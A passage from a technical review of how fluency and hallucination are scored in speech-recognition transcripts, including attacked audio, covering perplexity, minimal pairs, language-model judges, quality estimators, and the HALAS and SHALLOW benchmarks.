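| TextFooler, strong | −2.9 | 74 |
| HotFlip, mild | −3.7 | 62 |
| HotFlip, strong | −7.8 | 48 |
| TYC, mild | −14.4 | 30 |
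| TYC, strong | −20.7 | 28 |

ACPT ranks the five altered sets in the same order as the readers did. TextFooler's lead over the original reviews is only one review in 50.

However, the readers saw only the three best attacks, not the three that tended to produce word salad. ACPT looks less dependable on those three. In one setting, the DeepFool attack scored +0.5, a score that suggests its output was more fluent than the originals, although it shared almost no word sequences with them. Xu and colleagues describe DeepFool's sentences as incoherent and take such scores as a sign that the measure may be brittle.

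ACPT can also score a transcript higher just because it is shorter, which is a problem when an attack on a recogniser deletes words. Suppose XLNet gives every token a log-probability of −5. A clean transcript of 40 tokens then scores −39.9 and an attacked transcript of 10 tokens scores −24.0. ACPT rises by 15.9, even though the words are no easier to predict and the perplexity is the same.

### Testing a scoring model with minimal pairs

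Minimal pairs test the scoring model rather than a transcript. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built BLiMP, the collection that Salazar and colleagues used to compare language models, by writing templates for 67 grammatical contrasts and using a program to fill in the words, which made 1,000 pairs for each contrast. A model passes on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The two sentences have about the same length and nearly the same words, so length and rare vocabulary can explain little of the difference in probability.

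| Acceptable | Unacceptable | GPT-2 correct on this type (%) | People correct on this type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many girls insulted themselves | Many girls insulted herself | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| These casseroles disgust Kayla | These casseroles disgusts Kayla | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Rose wasn't disturbing Mark | Rose wasn't boasting Mark | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| No boy knew fewer than six guys | No boy knew at most six guys | 71.3 | 86.6 |
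| Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |

GPT-2 is excellent at judging agreement, such as "girls" with "themselves", but much weaker at spotting errors like "boasting Mark", where a real verb has an object it cannot take. Speech recognisers produce errors that are closer to "boasting Mark" than to faulty agreement.

Such results can rule out a scoring model, because one that cannot distinguish "disturbing Mark" from "boasting Mark" will not penalise the same mistake in a transcript. They don't provide a cut-off for scoring a transcript that has no matched version to compare it with. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises BLiMP's sentences as structurally uniform and often implausible. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that the comparison is still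 fair because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Even so, sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers" are very different from speech in a telephone call.

### Asking a language model for a rating

A language model that rates text is known as a judge. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, used one to evaluate attacks on document search, in which an attacker rewrites a document so that a search system ranks it higher. Their prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 5:

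| Rating | Meaning, in summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | Very hard to read, with errors that make the text almost incomprehensible |
| 2 | Difficult to read, with errors that hinder understanding |
| 3 | Understandable but somewhat awkward |
| 4 | Mostly fluent, with minor errors that do not affect readability |
| 5 | Perfectly fluent |

The prompt then tells the judge to consider only fluency and readability and to ignore the content, the meaning and "whether it is an adversarial attack". With GPT-4o mini as the judge, SentAttack's documents averaged 3.77 and those of a rival method averaged 3.81. Each average covers 32 documents, so the difference totals about 1.3 rating points, slightly more than the effect of rating one document one point lower.

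A judge probably cannot ignore meaning here, because deciding whether errors "hinder understanding" requires trying to understand the text. Mentioning attacks may also affect the judge's ratings. When Tonni and colleagues told people that most of the reviews were altered, people found even the unaltered ones more suspicious.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether language models used as judges can rate different qualities separately. They made 18 kinds of change to good texts, each intended to damage one quality without affecting unrelated ones. For example, swapping neighbouring words should lower the rating for grammar, while changing "Josh will call Brian" to "Josh will not call Brian" should lower only the rating for agreement with the source. Even GPT-4 confused the criteria. In a preliminary test on summaries, GPT-3.5's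 ratings for different qualities were also more closely correlated than people's ratings were.

Newer judges may do better than those, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) still cites the same study as a reason to doubt that a judge's fluency score measures fluency alone. Some researchers now give judges more explicit instructions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs the judge not to penalise false or implausible claims, casual style or text that stops early, and allows a tie between two texts. Most of these instructions would suit transcripts well.

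An evaluator can adapt Hu, Gao and colleagues' method to check whether a judge rates only fluency, as instructed. The judge should give "I am worried about the price" and "I am not worried about the price" the same fluency rating, and it should also rate the sentences with "symbicort" and "civil court" equally. If it gives the "civil court" sentence a lower rating, it is rating plausibility as well. That might help to find errors, but a lower score would no longer show that an attack had made the language less fluent.

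### Agreement with human ratings

How well judges match people depends heavily on the texts. In Macocco and colleagues' study of steered language models, the judge rated fluency from 0 to 2, and its ratings agreed with the researchers' at a kappa of 0.62. The researchers agreed with each other at 0.82 on average, but that figure covers several criteria and only 30 texts. Many of the bad texts were repetitive loops, which are easy to recognise.

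Subtler differences are harder to judge. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how language models respond to non-native English, combines LanguageTool with a judge that rates writing on five dimensions. In a check of the judge's calibration, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.47, which the paper considers moderately good for a task that people also find hard. Two of the dimensions were content and organisation, so the average does not measure fluency alone. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists a study of legal-decision summaries in which the correlation with lawyers' ratings was 0.07 for clarity and coherence and about 0.3 for more concrete qualities.

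Averaging several judges can help. In *M-GATE*, the mean score of three judges on a five-point scale correlated at about 0.8 with the mean score of three people, both for widely used languages and for those with little training text. The judges agreed with each other more than the people did (an alpha of 0.82 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). Models trained on similar text may share mistakes, so higher agreement does not necessarily mean better judgments.

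Judges also tend to give similar scores when they rate texts one at a time. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes a judge's scores for language learners as coarse and nearly tied. Fluency in that paper means smooth delivery rather than well-formed text, but a five-point scale has the same limitation for transcripts. If most clean and attacked transcripts get a 4, the scores do little to distinguish them.

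### Prompts, models and versions

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten recent models as judges, using three prompts and four rating scales. The models rated how positive or toxic a sentence was, not how fluent. Their ratings were close to people's, with a mean bias of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. But changing only the scale could shift the bias by up to 0.93 points, and the choice of model mattered most. Toxicity ratings, on which people agreed less, were more sensitive to the prompt, and detailed instructions with examples reduced their average bias from 0.21 to 0.12. Fluency is also partly a matter of taste, so fluency ratings may behave more like toxicity ratings.

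Essay marking offers evidence closer to fluency. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 school essays. On the Portuguese essays, all the models' marks correlated similarly with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the most and least severe models differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Replacing a model with another version shifted the marks in all five cases tested, by up to 133 points. An equivalent shift on a scale from 1 to 5 would be about half a point, more than ten times the difference between SentAttack and its rival.

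If a judge is equally severe with every text, its severity cancels out in a comparison of clean and attacked transcripts of the same recordings. But that severity makes ratings from different studies impossible to compare unless the studies use the same judge, version and prompt. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated ratings from the same judge made them more stable but not more accurate.

Many researchers never look for these problems. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly compared its ratings with human ratings.

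### Preference for familiar text

Evidence is mixed on whether language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of equally good texts and found that eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that the preference was no longer significant after corrections for quality and each judge's severity.

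A judge rarely rates a transcript it generated, so a general bias toward predictable text would matter more than a bias toward its own text. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. If this holds for transcripts, a judge has some of the same faults as perplexity. For example, it might score "kiss the sky" above "kiss this guy".

Perplexity only partly explains judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and reported a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined only the texts that were most predictable to each judge. Judges still clearly favoured their own answers on programming tasks, but hardly at all on medical questions.

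Some newer recognisers contain a full language model, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. A Qwen judge may therefore be a poor choice for rating a Qwen recogniser's transcripts, unless a second judge from another developer also rates them.

### Quality estimators for recogniser output

Quality estimators are trained on recogniser output, which avoids the mismatch with textbook sentences, but they usually predict accuracy rather than fluency. In *NoRefER*, Yuksel, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) ran 134 hours of online video through six versions of Whisper, compressed to different degrees. They assumed that, of any two versions, the more compressed one would produce the worse transcript. This gave them about 800,000 ranked pairs of transcripts without human transcription.

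A small language model learns to give the better transcript of each pair the higher score. If it scores the better one a and the worse one b, the training penalty is:

loss = −w × ln[1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))]

Here w is the word error rate between the two transcripts, so the penalty for ranking them in the wrong order is larger when they differ more. With w = 0.4, scores of 2 and 0.5 give a penalty of 0.08 in the right order and 0.68 in the wrong order.

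This teaches the model to rank transcripts of the same recording, but not to compare transcripts of different recordings. Yuksel and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also used about 148,000 transcripts with known error rates. The table compares how well its scores and the perplexity of a multilingual language model tracked word error rate, measured by rank correlation.

| Test recordings | NoRefER | Perplexity |
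|---|---|---|
| Short read sentences, English | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Short read sentences, French | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Audiobooks, English | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Meetings of non-native English speakers | 0.44 | −0.02 |

NoRefER is clearly better than perplexity at this task, but it never receives the audio. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying on patterns of syntax, grammar and spelling in the transcript. It works because ordinary recognition errors usually affect these patterns.

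A deliberate attack can break that link. *OWLS* found that larger recognisers tended to give more coherent output when they failed, so a large recogniser under attack may produce false sentences without the traces that NoRefER has learned to detect. Such a transcript would get a good score, which an evaluator might mistake for evidence of accuracy. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) notes that many earlier estimators also depended on particular recognisers or subject areas, and attacked audio differs greatly from the recordings they were trained on.

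Later methods add information that the transcript lacks. Lathouwers and colleagues studied children reading aloud and accepted a transcript only if it matched the text on the page exactly. This selected 42% of the clearer recordings, and at least 98.3% of these were correct. The method works only when the evaluator knows the intended text. *Read What You Hear* needs no such text because it scores a transcript by how well it predicts the recorded speech. Using it to choose among Whisper's five best transcripts of telephone conversations reduced the word error rate from 15.0% to 11.9%. The tests covered ordinary noise rather than attacks. The score measures faithfulness, so it could accompany a fluency score but not replace one.

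### Gains over perplexity and grammar checkers, and new errors

Language-model judges largely solve perplexity's problem with loops, because they can recognise repeated text as abnormal even when its words are predictable. Judges and classifiers both give scores within fixed limits, so one short transcript cannot dominate an average as it can with perplexity. Evaluators can also prompt a judge to ignore missing capitals, false starts and dialect, but they still have to test whether it does.

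Unlike LanguageTool, classifiers and judges can assess a whole sentence, so they can detect word salad that breaks no listed rule. But their results are harder to check. LanguageTool marks a passage and names a rule, so a reader can see, for example, that a flag concerns a quotation mark. A classifier gives only a number, so when BERT classified word salad as acceptable, nothing in its output showed the error. A judge can explain its rating, and Hu, Gao and colleagues found that asking GPT-3.5 to analyse a text before rating it raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.40 to 0.52. The explanations also showed that it was considering qualities it had not been asked about.

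A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, as happened to one of Sunkavalli's judges midway through the study. GPT-2 and LanguageTool don't have this problem, because anyone can keep an old copy and run it again. Sunkavalli recommends having people mark 30 to 100 of the texts to correct a judge's severity, and regularly giving the judge the same 20 texts to see whether its marks have changed. In the essay study, those 20 texts were enough to detect four of the five version changes.

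## Perplexity thresholds in tests for hallucinated speech

A fluency score cannot detect a hallucination by itself, because correct transcripts are usually fluent too. A test for hallucinated speech also has to measure how far the transcript departs from what the speaker said. Frieske and Shi (2024) built such a test from three scores, including perplexity, in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*. Atwany and colleagues later compared the test with human judgements and reported an agreement of zero.

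### The three-threshold rule

Frieske and Shi define a hallucination as a fluent transcript whose meaning is unrelated to the speech. Their rule labels a transcript as a hallucination if it meets all three of these conditions:

| Score | Condition | What the condition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | above 30% | transcripts that are roughly right |
| Cosine similarity to the reference | below 0.2 | errors that keep part of the meaning |
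| Perplexity | below 200 | nonsense |

Cosine similarity compares two texts after a program has turned each into a list of numbers, or vector. For an output vector o and a reference vector r:

cos(o, r) = (o · r) / (‖o‖ × ‖r‖)

The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Frieske and Shi do not name the kind of vector they used, but their results suggest word counts or something similar. Many hallucinations had a similarity of 0.0. Word counts normally give that score when two texts share no words, but vectors that a neural network produces to represent meaning rarely do. They also tried splitting the texts into syllables, but stopped because long sentences then seemed similar whatever they were about. If the vectors were word counts, the score measures shared words rather than meaning.

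Two of the three scores need a reference, so the rule suits testing recognisers rather than monitoring them in everyday use.

### Recognisers trained on mismatched labels

To test the rule, Frieske and Shi needed recognisers prone to hallucinate. They trained five versions of the same encoder-decoder recogniser on 360 hours of audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. For four of them, they added recordings paired with the wrong transcripts. They began with 10,000 of these pairs and later used 20,000, because the first batch produced few hallucinations. The error rates below are from the experiment with 10,000 pairs, averaged over four test sets.

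| Mismatched pairs added | Average WER (%) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | – |
| Repeated recordings, each time with a different wrong transcript | 12.2 | little change |
| Different recordings, each with a different wrong transcript | 13.9 | more hallucinations when the audio is noisy |
| Ten wrong pairs, repeated many times | 15.4 | oscillation |
| Different recordings with the same few wrong transcripts | 27.4 | copies of those transcripts |

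The third row matters most to Frieske and Shi's argument. The recogniser in that row had an error rate only 2.5 points above the baseline, and lower than that of the recogniser that tended to loop, but it was the one that invented sentences in response to noise. These sentences were mostly new, since a search of the training transcripts for the closest matches found little in common beyond an occasional name or term.

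Their procedure first transcribes each recording unaltered. If the word error rate is already above 30%, the program applies the other two conditions and counts any hallucination as natural. Otherwise, it adds a burst of random noise to the start of the recording, transcribes it again and applies all three conditions to the new transcript. A recogniser is susceptible if it hallucinates more with the added noise than without it.

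The idea of disturbing the start came from machine translation, where Lee and colleagues found that an extra word at the beginning of a sentence caused the most hallucinations. For LibriSpeech, one second of noise at half the maximum amplitude worked best. Noise throughout the recording made the recognisers mishear more words but not hallucinate more. The one-second burst was too weak to have much effect on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings that are often noisy already.

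Random noise is much cruder than a perturbation computed by an attacker. But the procedure compares transcripts of the same recording before and after adding noise, which is useful for studying attacks.

### Flan-T5 and the limit of 200

Frieske and Shi computed perplexity with two scoring models, GPT-2 and Google's Flan-T5 Small, and chose Flan-T5 because it gave fewer extreme values. This would be a good reason if they were averaging perplexities, but it matters much less for a fixed threshold, because a transcript fails whether its perplexity is 500 or 5,000. A narrower range also does not show that Flan-T5 is better at recognising fluent text, and Frieske and Shi did not compare either model's scores with human ratings.

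Unlike GPT-2, Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, which calculates the probability of an output text given an input text. The perplexity of a transcript therefore depends on the input the evaluator supplies, which Frieske and Shi do not specify. Another team using the same model and limit could get different results.

The limit also depends on the unit. Frieske and Shi calculate perplexity per word, whereas many programs calculate it per token. If a ten-word transcript has 13 tokens, a perplexity of 200 per word equals only about 59 per token. Someone who applied the limit of 200 to per-token values would accept much less fluent text.

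Frieske and Shi set all three thresholds by hand after looking at the score distributions. For cosine similarity, they saw separate peaks for hallucinations and misheard words and put the threshold between the two. They acknowledge that the thresholds reflect their own datasets and that an automatic method would generalise better.

Perplexity did not separate the kinds of error. Frieske and Shi found it less useful than cosine similarity and kept it only to exclude word salad, repeated syllables and other nonsense. They say the same of ROUGE, a score for summaries that they tried as a second measure of fluency. They used the version that counts the single words a text shares with a reference, regardless of order, so it cannot distinguish a sentence from the same words in a random order.

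### Three sample errors

Frieske and Shi print one example of each kind of error, without scores:

| Kind of error | Reference | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic error (misheard words) | millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch | miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch |
| Hallucination | captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now | will you let annabel ask her if she sees what it is … (34 words in all) |
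| Oscillation | indeed ah | a ay indeed ay ay ay … (12 words, 10 of them "ay") |

The word error rates can be calculated from the texts. The cosine similarities below assume that the vectors are word counts, and the last two perplexity entries are estimates.

| Kind of error | WER (%) | Cosine similarity | Perplexity below 200? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic error | 50 | 0.67 | makes no difference | not a hallucination |
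| Hallucination | 283 | 0 | probably | hallucination |
| Oscillation | 550 | 0.07 | quite possibly | quite possibly a hallucination |

The rule handles the first two correctly. The miller sentence is word salad, but its cosine similarity excludes it regardless of its perplexity. The Annabel passage shares no words with the reference, and it is long and normal enough that its perplexity should be well under 200.

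The rule can mislabel the third example, which is a loop, as a hallucination. Frieske and Shi expect oscillations to have a high cosine similarity, because a loop often follows a correct transcript. Here the only correct word is "indeed", and the ten copies of "ay" dominate the vector. Only a high perplexity could then keep the transcript from being labeled a hallucination, but repetition lowers perplexity. Suppose that each of the first four words has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of the other eight, all "ay", has a probability of one half. The perplexity is then about 34, which is low enough for the rule to label the loop a hallucination.

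The rule also fails to flag many of the errors that readers are most likely to miss. If a recogniser writes "he knows about that" for "never mind about that", the word error rate is 50%, but the cosine similarity is 0.5 because half the words match. Dropping "not" from "I am not worried about the price" gives a word error rate of only 14%. Both transcripts are partly related to the speech, so neither is a hallucination by Frieske and Shi's definition, but both could mislead someone.

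### A language model instead of thresholds

Atwany and colleagues, who tested about 20 recognisers in 2025, instead gave GPT-4o mini the reference and the transcript and asked it to label each transcript as a hallucination error, a non-hallucination error or no error. They used a second prompt to split the non-hallucination errors into phonetic errors, oscillations and language errors. The hallucination rate is the share of transcripts labelled as hallucination errors.

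To check these labels, the researchers collected 500 transcripts from several recognisers and had two people from a pool of 20 judge each one. They kept only transcripts with a word error rate above 60%. They also shuffled 50 of the transcripts, presumably by swapping them between recordings, to create artificial hallucinations. They then applied Frieske and Shi's rule, with the original limits and Flan-T5, and compared all the results.

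| Compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.71 |
| People and GPT-4o mini | 0.60 |
| People and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
| People and the three-threshold rule | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini and the rule | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and the rule | 0.14 |

The way the researchers chose the 500 transcripts should ensure that each one meets the rule's first condition, so the rule's results depended only on cosine similarity and perplexity.

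### The agreement of zero

An earlier version of the paper labels these figures "raw agreement scores", and the published text still calls the 0.71 raw agreement. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. A value of 0.00 would mean the rule and the people disagreed about almost every transcript.

The published paper prints eight examples, and the rule gives "no" for all of them. People answered "no" to one, in which "hungry action hippos fruit" became "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" That match alone does not contradict the table, because the example may not be among the 500, and even two matches in 500 would round to 0.00.

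The other figures make it harder to believe that the scores measure raw agreement. If there were only two possible labels and the rule disagreed with both human judges every time, the judges would always agree with each other, and their score would be 1.00 rather than 0.71. This argument is not conclusive, because the earlier version lists the two judges separately and may have compared the rule with only one of them. The judges may also have used all three labels.

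Alternatively, the figures may be corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa, the best-known score of this kind, compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that would be expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If people answer "no" for 20% of the transcripts and a rule answers "no" for all of them, the two agree on 20%, exactly as chance predicts, so kappa is zero. A rule that never detects a hallucination would therefore produce the figure in the table.

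But a rule that always answers "no" would also score exactly zero against GPT-4o mini and Gemini, and the table gives 0.10 and 0.14. If these are chance-corrected scores for the same transcripts, the rule must have answered "yes" at least sometimes. The paper's appendix supports this, because it reports that heuristic methods often mistake phonetic errors and oscillations for hallucinations, which a rule that always answers "no" could not do. The "ay ay ay" example shows how Frieske and Shi's rule could make this mistake.

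In at least one test in the appendix, "agreement" also seems to mean a chance-corrected score. When Atwany and colleagues removed capital letters, punctuation and filler words, 12 of GPT-4o mini's 500 labels changed. That means 97.6% stayed the same, but the paper gives the agreement as 0.9324. Kappa would have that value if chance agreement were about 0.65, which is plausible if nearly four fifths of the transcripts had the same label.

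Most likely, the rule sometimes returned "yes" but matched the human labels no better than chance. The scale also affects how consistent the human judges appear. With a chance agreement of 0.65, a kappa of 0.71 would mean that two people gave the same label about 90% of the time, while a raw agreement of 0.71 would be only slightly better than chance.

On either scale, GPT-4o mini matched people much better than the rule did. The table does not show which of the rule's conditions failed. In one printed example, a speaker in a legal recording said "it can't be done" and the recogniser wrote "I'm going to start with the first one." The rule did not classify this as a hallucination. The two sentences share no words, so their cosine similarity would be 0 if the rule used word counts, and only the perplexity limit could have caused that result. The recogniser's sentence is fluent, but it has only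 eight words, and short texts tend to have high perplexities. If the rule used another kind of vector, cosine similarity could be responsible instead.

The comparison also put the rule at a disadvantage, because Frieske and Shi had chosen its limits for one recogniser design and mainly for audiobooks. Atwany and colleagues applied those limits unchanged to many recognisers and to meetings, medical consultations and court recordings. The result is good evidence against reusing the limits unchanged, but weaker evidence against using perplexity to detect hallucinated speech.

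### Hallucination rates on attacked audio

Atwany and colleagues also tested the recognisers on deliberately altered speech. Their description matches RaphaelOlivier's public dataset *librispeech_asr_adversarial*, which contains 85 LibriSpeech sentences, each with a weaker perturbation, a stronger one, and the weaker one combined with simulated room echo. This makes 255 recordings, and Atwany and colleagues' percentages for this test are multiples of 1/255. The attack is targeted, so the dataset includes both what each speaker said and what the attacker wanted the recogniser to write.

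| Recogniser | WER, ordinary LibriSpeech (%) | Hallucination rate, ordinary LibriSpeech (%) | WER, attacked (%) | Hallucination rate, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 2.0 | 0.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| Whisper-tiny | 7.6 | 1.7 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| wav2vec2 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 100.1 | 96.5 |
| HuBERT | 2.2 | 0.1 | 109.8 | 100.0 |

HuBERT and Whisper-large-v3 are equally accurate on ordinary recordings, but the attack affected HuBERT far more. The hallucination rates seem to show that all of HuBERT's attacked transcripts were fluent but invented, which would be odd for an encoder-only recogniser, since it has no decoder to keep its output fluent.

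However, the hallucination rate does not measure how many attacked transcripts were fluent, because GPT-4o mini's instructions do not require a hallucination to be fluent. They define a hallucination as "fabricated, contradictory, or invented information" that the reference does not support, and they count any words or phrases absent from the reference. They classify errors that make a text incoherent as non-hallucinations. A string of non-words could fit either category, since it is incoherent and absent from the reference.

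HuBERT's transcripts may well still have been fluent, because the attackers designed the dataset to make recognisers write sentences they had chosen. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), which appears to be the dataset's source, lists HuBERT among the kinds of recogniser that the dataset partially fools. Some of HuBERT's "hallucinations" are therefore likely to be the attackers' sentences, in whole or in part.

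GPT-4o mini's more detailed labels fit this explanation. It found phonetic errors in 66% of HuBERT's transcripts of recordings made in people's homes. It found no phonetic errors, oscillations or language errors in the attacked transcripts, which all seemed unrelated to the speech.

If this is right, "hallucination" is misleading here, because the sentence had a basis in the audio, namely a perturbation designed to produce it. A fluency score for such a transcript would mostly measure how well formed the attacker's chosen sentence was.

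The wav2vec2 transcripts are harder to interpret. RaphaelOlivier reports results for a smaller version of wav2vec2 than the one Atwany and colleagues tested. Its word error rate was 108% against the speaker's words, and 49.5% or 58.2% against the target, depending on perturbation strength. The attack evidently destroyed the original sentence but produced only about half of the new one correctly. The rest could be gibberish, near misses or missing words, and a hallucination rate of 96.5% does not distinguish these cases.

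Many of Whisper-large-v3's hallucinated transcripts probably mixed real and false words. Its overall word error rate was 33.3%, and half of its transcripts contained a hallucination. Even if all the errors were in that half, the word error rate there would be only about 67%, assuming sentences of similar length. Mixing real and false words could make a transcript either more convincing than a planted sentence or less grammatical, but GPT-4o mini gives it the same label in both cases.

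### Human labels in HALAS

*HALAS*, published in 2026, has labels from people who listened to the recordings. Its makers ran seven recognisers on company earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries and selected 3,611 short clips that the recognisers transcribed very differently. Two paid annotators judged every transcript and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87. They marked the exact words concerned and used three labels:

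| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | words that do not correspond to any sound in the recording |
| Looping | repetition of something the speaker did say |
| Looping hallucination | repetition of something the speaker did not say |

The rule's oscillation example would be mainly a looping hallucination under this scheme, since nobody said "ay". Atwany and colleagues use the same transcript in their prompt as an example of an error that is not a hallucination, so results from the two studies are not directly comparable.

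Jasiński and colleagues, who include the makers of *HALAS*, used its labels to test Atwany and colleagues' prompt on transcripts from Whisper-large-v3. GPT-4o mini found 62.6% of the hallucinations, but only 30.1% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 35.7%, and half of its flags were right. These figures imply that about 15% of the transcripts contained hallucinations, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 85% of the time. Gemini was right 84.5% of the time and GPT-4o mini 71.7%. In Atwany and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini gave its hallucination labels an average confidence rating of 9.8 out of 10.

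The task was harder here than with the 500 transcripts, which all had high error rates and included artificial hallucinations. Many hallucinations in *HALAS* are only a word or two long. The most common across the seven recognisers include "you", "thank you" and "okay". On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent phrases make up 55% of its hallucinations.

A perplexity limit works poorly for such short phrases. "Thank you" is fluent, but a two-word transcript can easily have a perplexity above 200. If the phrase comes at the end of a long and otherwise correct transcript, it hardly changes the perplexity, and the word error rate may stay below 30%.

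*HALAS* also tests how well GPT-2's perplexity separates transcripts with hallucinations from those without, using the same measure as Hu and colleagues, on which guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity scored no more than 0.62 across the seven recognisers. For Whisper-large-v3 alone, Jasiński and colleagues report 0.66, compared with 0.82 for character error rate, which needs a reference transcript. The best score without a reference was 0.68, for the number of characters per second of audio, which is high when a recogniser writes more than anyone could have said in that time.

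These results do not directly test Frieske and Shi's use of perplexity. They treat low perplexity as a sign of hallucination, but only among transcripts already known to be badly wrong. *HALAS* compares hallucinated transcripts with all the others, most of which are probably fluent. Jasiński and colleagues included perplexity to find odd-looking text, which suggests that they expected hallucinations to have high perplexity.

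Whisper applies similar thresholds to the average log-probability of its output, how far the text can be compressed (repetitive text compresses well) and the probability that the recording contains no speech. If a transcript looks doubtful, Whisper tries again with more randomness. Jasiński and colleagues trained a classifier on these three values to detect hallucinations, but its F1 score was only 23.6%. F1 combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of flags that were correct. The average log-probability is closely related to perplexity but also takes the audio into account, so access to the audio did not make this kind of score reliable.

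*HALAS* is more promising for testing whether fluency scores are worse for transcripts that loop, as they should be. Every recording has seven transcripts, so an evaluator could compare one that loops with another recogniser's normal transcript of the same speech, which keeps the subject and speaker the same. The marked passages would also let an evaluator score the invented words separately from the correct ones around them.

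Only about 1.1% of the transcripts, roughly 270, contain a loop, and more than 100 of these come from a single recogniser, Canary-1B-Flash. Whisper-large-v3 produced just 18, which explains why a measure of repetition scored 0.503 at finding its hallucinations, almost the same as guessing.

*HALAS* cannot show whether a score detects word salad, because the annotators did not rate fluency. They left phonetic errors unmarked, so a transcript like "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch" would count as free of hallucinations despite making no sense. A hallucinated passage may or may not be fluent. The recordings are also all natural speech, so to test fluency scores on attacked transcripts, researchers would need to add attacked audio and separately ask people how well the text reads.

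## The grammar score in the SHALLOW benchmark

The tests for hallucinated speech described so far put each transcript into a category. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHALLOW, a benchmark that gives each transcript four scores instead. One of them, the morphological score, mostly measures how far the transcript's sentence structure differs from the reference's, although it uses LanguageTool and looks like a measure of grammaticality. A fluent transcript can therefore score as badly as an ungrammatical one.

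### Four separate scores

All four scores need a reference, and lower is better. The lexical score combines the shares of inserted, substituted and deleted words, with the most weight on insertions. The phonetic score measures how different the transcript and the reference would sound. The semantic score uses language models to compare their meanings, phrase by phrase and as a whole. The morphological score covers sentence structure and grammar.

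Koudounas and colleagues chose not to combine these into one number because that would hide the differences they want to show. For example, a hospital might care most about changes in meaning, while a developer might want to know whether an update reduced one kind of error but increased another. Atwany and colleagues used a language model to classify errors, but Koudounas and colleagues wanted to avoid this because such a model can hallucinate too.

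Their argument for separate scores also applies within the morphological score, which adds together two quite different measurements.

### Structural divergence and grammatical errors

The morphological score is:

ME = 0.4 × SD + 0.6 × GE

SD is structural divergence, which compares the grammatical links in the two texts. A program called a parser links each word to the word it depends on. In "He painted the fence", "he" is the subject of "painted", "fence" is its object, and "the" belongs to "fence". The main verb, "painted", gets a link of its own as the root of the sentence. If R is the set of links in the reference and H the set in the transcript, then:

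SD = 1 − |R ∩ H| / |R ∪ H|

The fraction is the number of links that the texts share, divided by the number of distinct links across the two texts. SD is 0 if all the links match and 1 if none do.

GE is a weighted rate of the errors that LanguageTool finds in the transcript:

GE = (0.4 × grammar errors + 0.3 × spelling errors + 0.3 × punctuation errors) / number of words

Koudounas and colleagues give GE the larger weight in the morphological score because they think grammatical errors affect understanding more directly. But GE is usually small. One grammar error in a ten-word transcript makes it 0.04, which adds only 0.024 to the score, while structural divergence can add as much as 0.4.

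### Fluent transcripts with poor scores

Suppose a recogniser writes "He destroyed the fence" for "He painted the fence". Each sentence has four links, but they share only the one between "the" and "fence", because the other three involve the verb. That is one of seven distinct links, so SD is 6/7, or 0.857. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.34, the published score, even though the transcript has no grammatical errors.

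The same calculation reproduces other published scores. The links and divergences in this table are recalculated from the formula, and only the last column comes from Koudounas and colleagues.

| Reference | Transcript | Shared links | SD | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can not rotate my neck | I can rotate my neck | 5 of 6 | 0.167 | 0.07 |
| They are playing chess outside | They are playing chess outside with magical stones | 5 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
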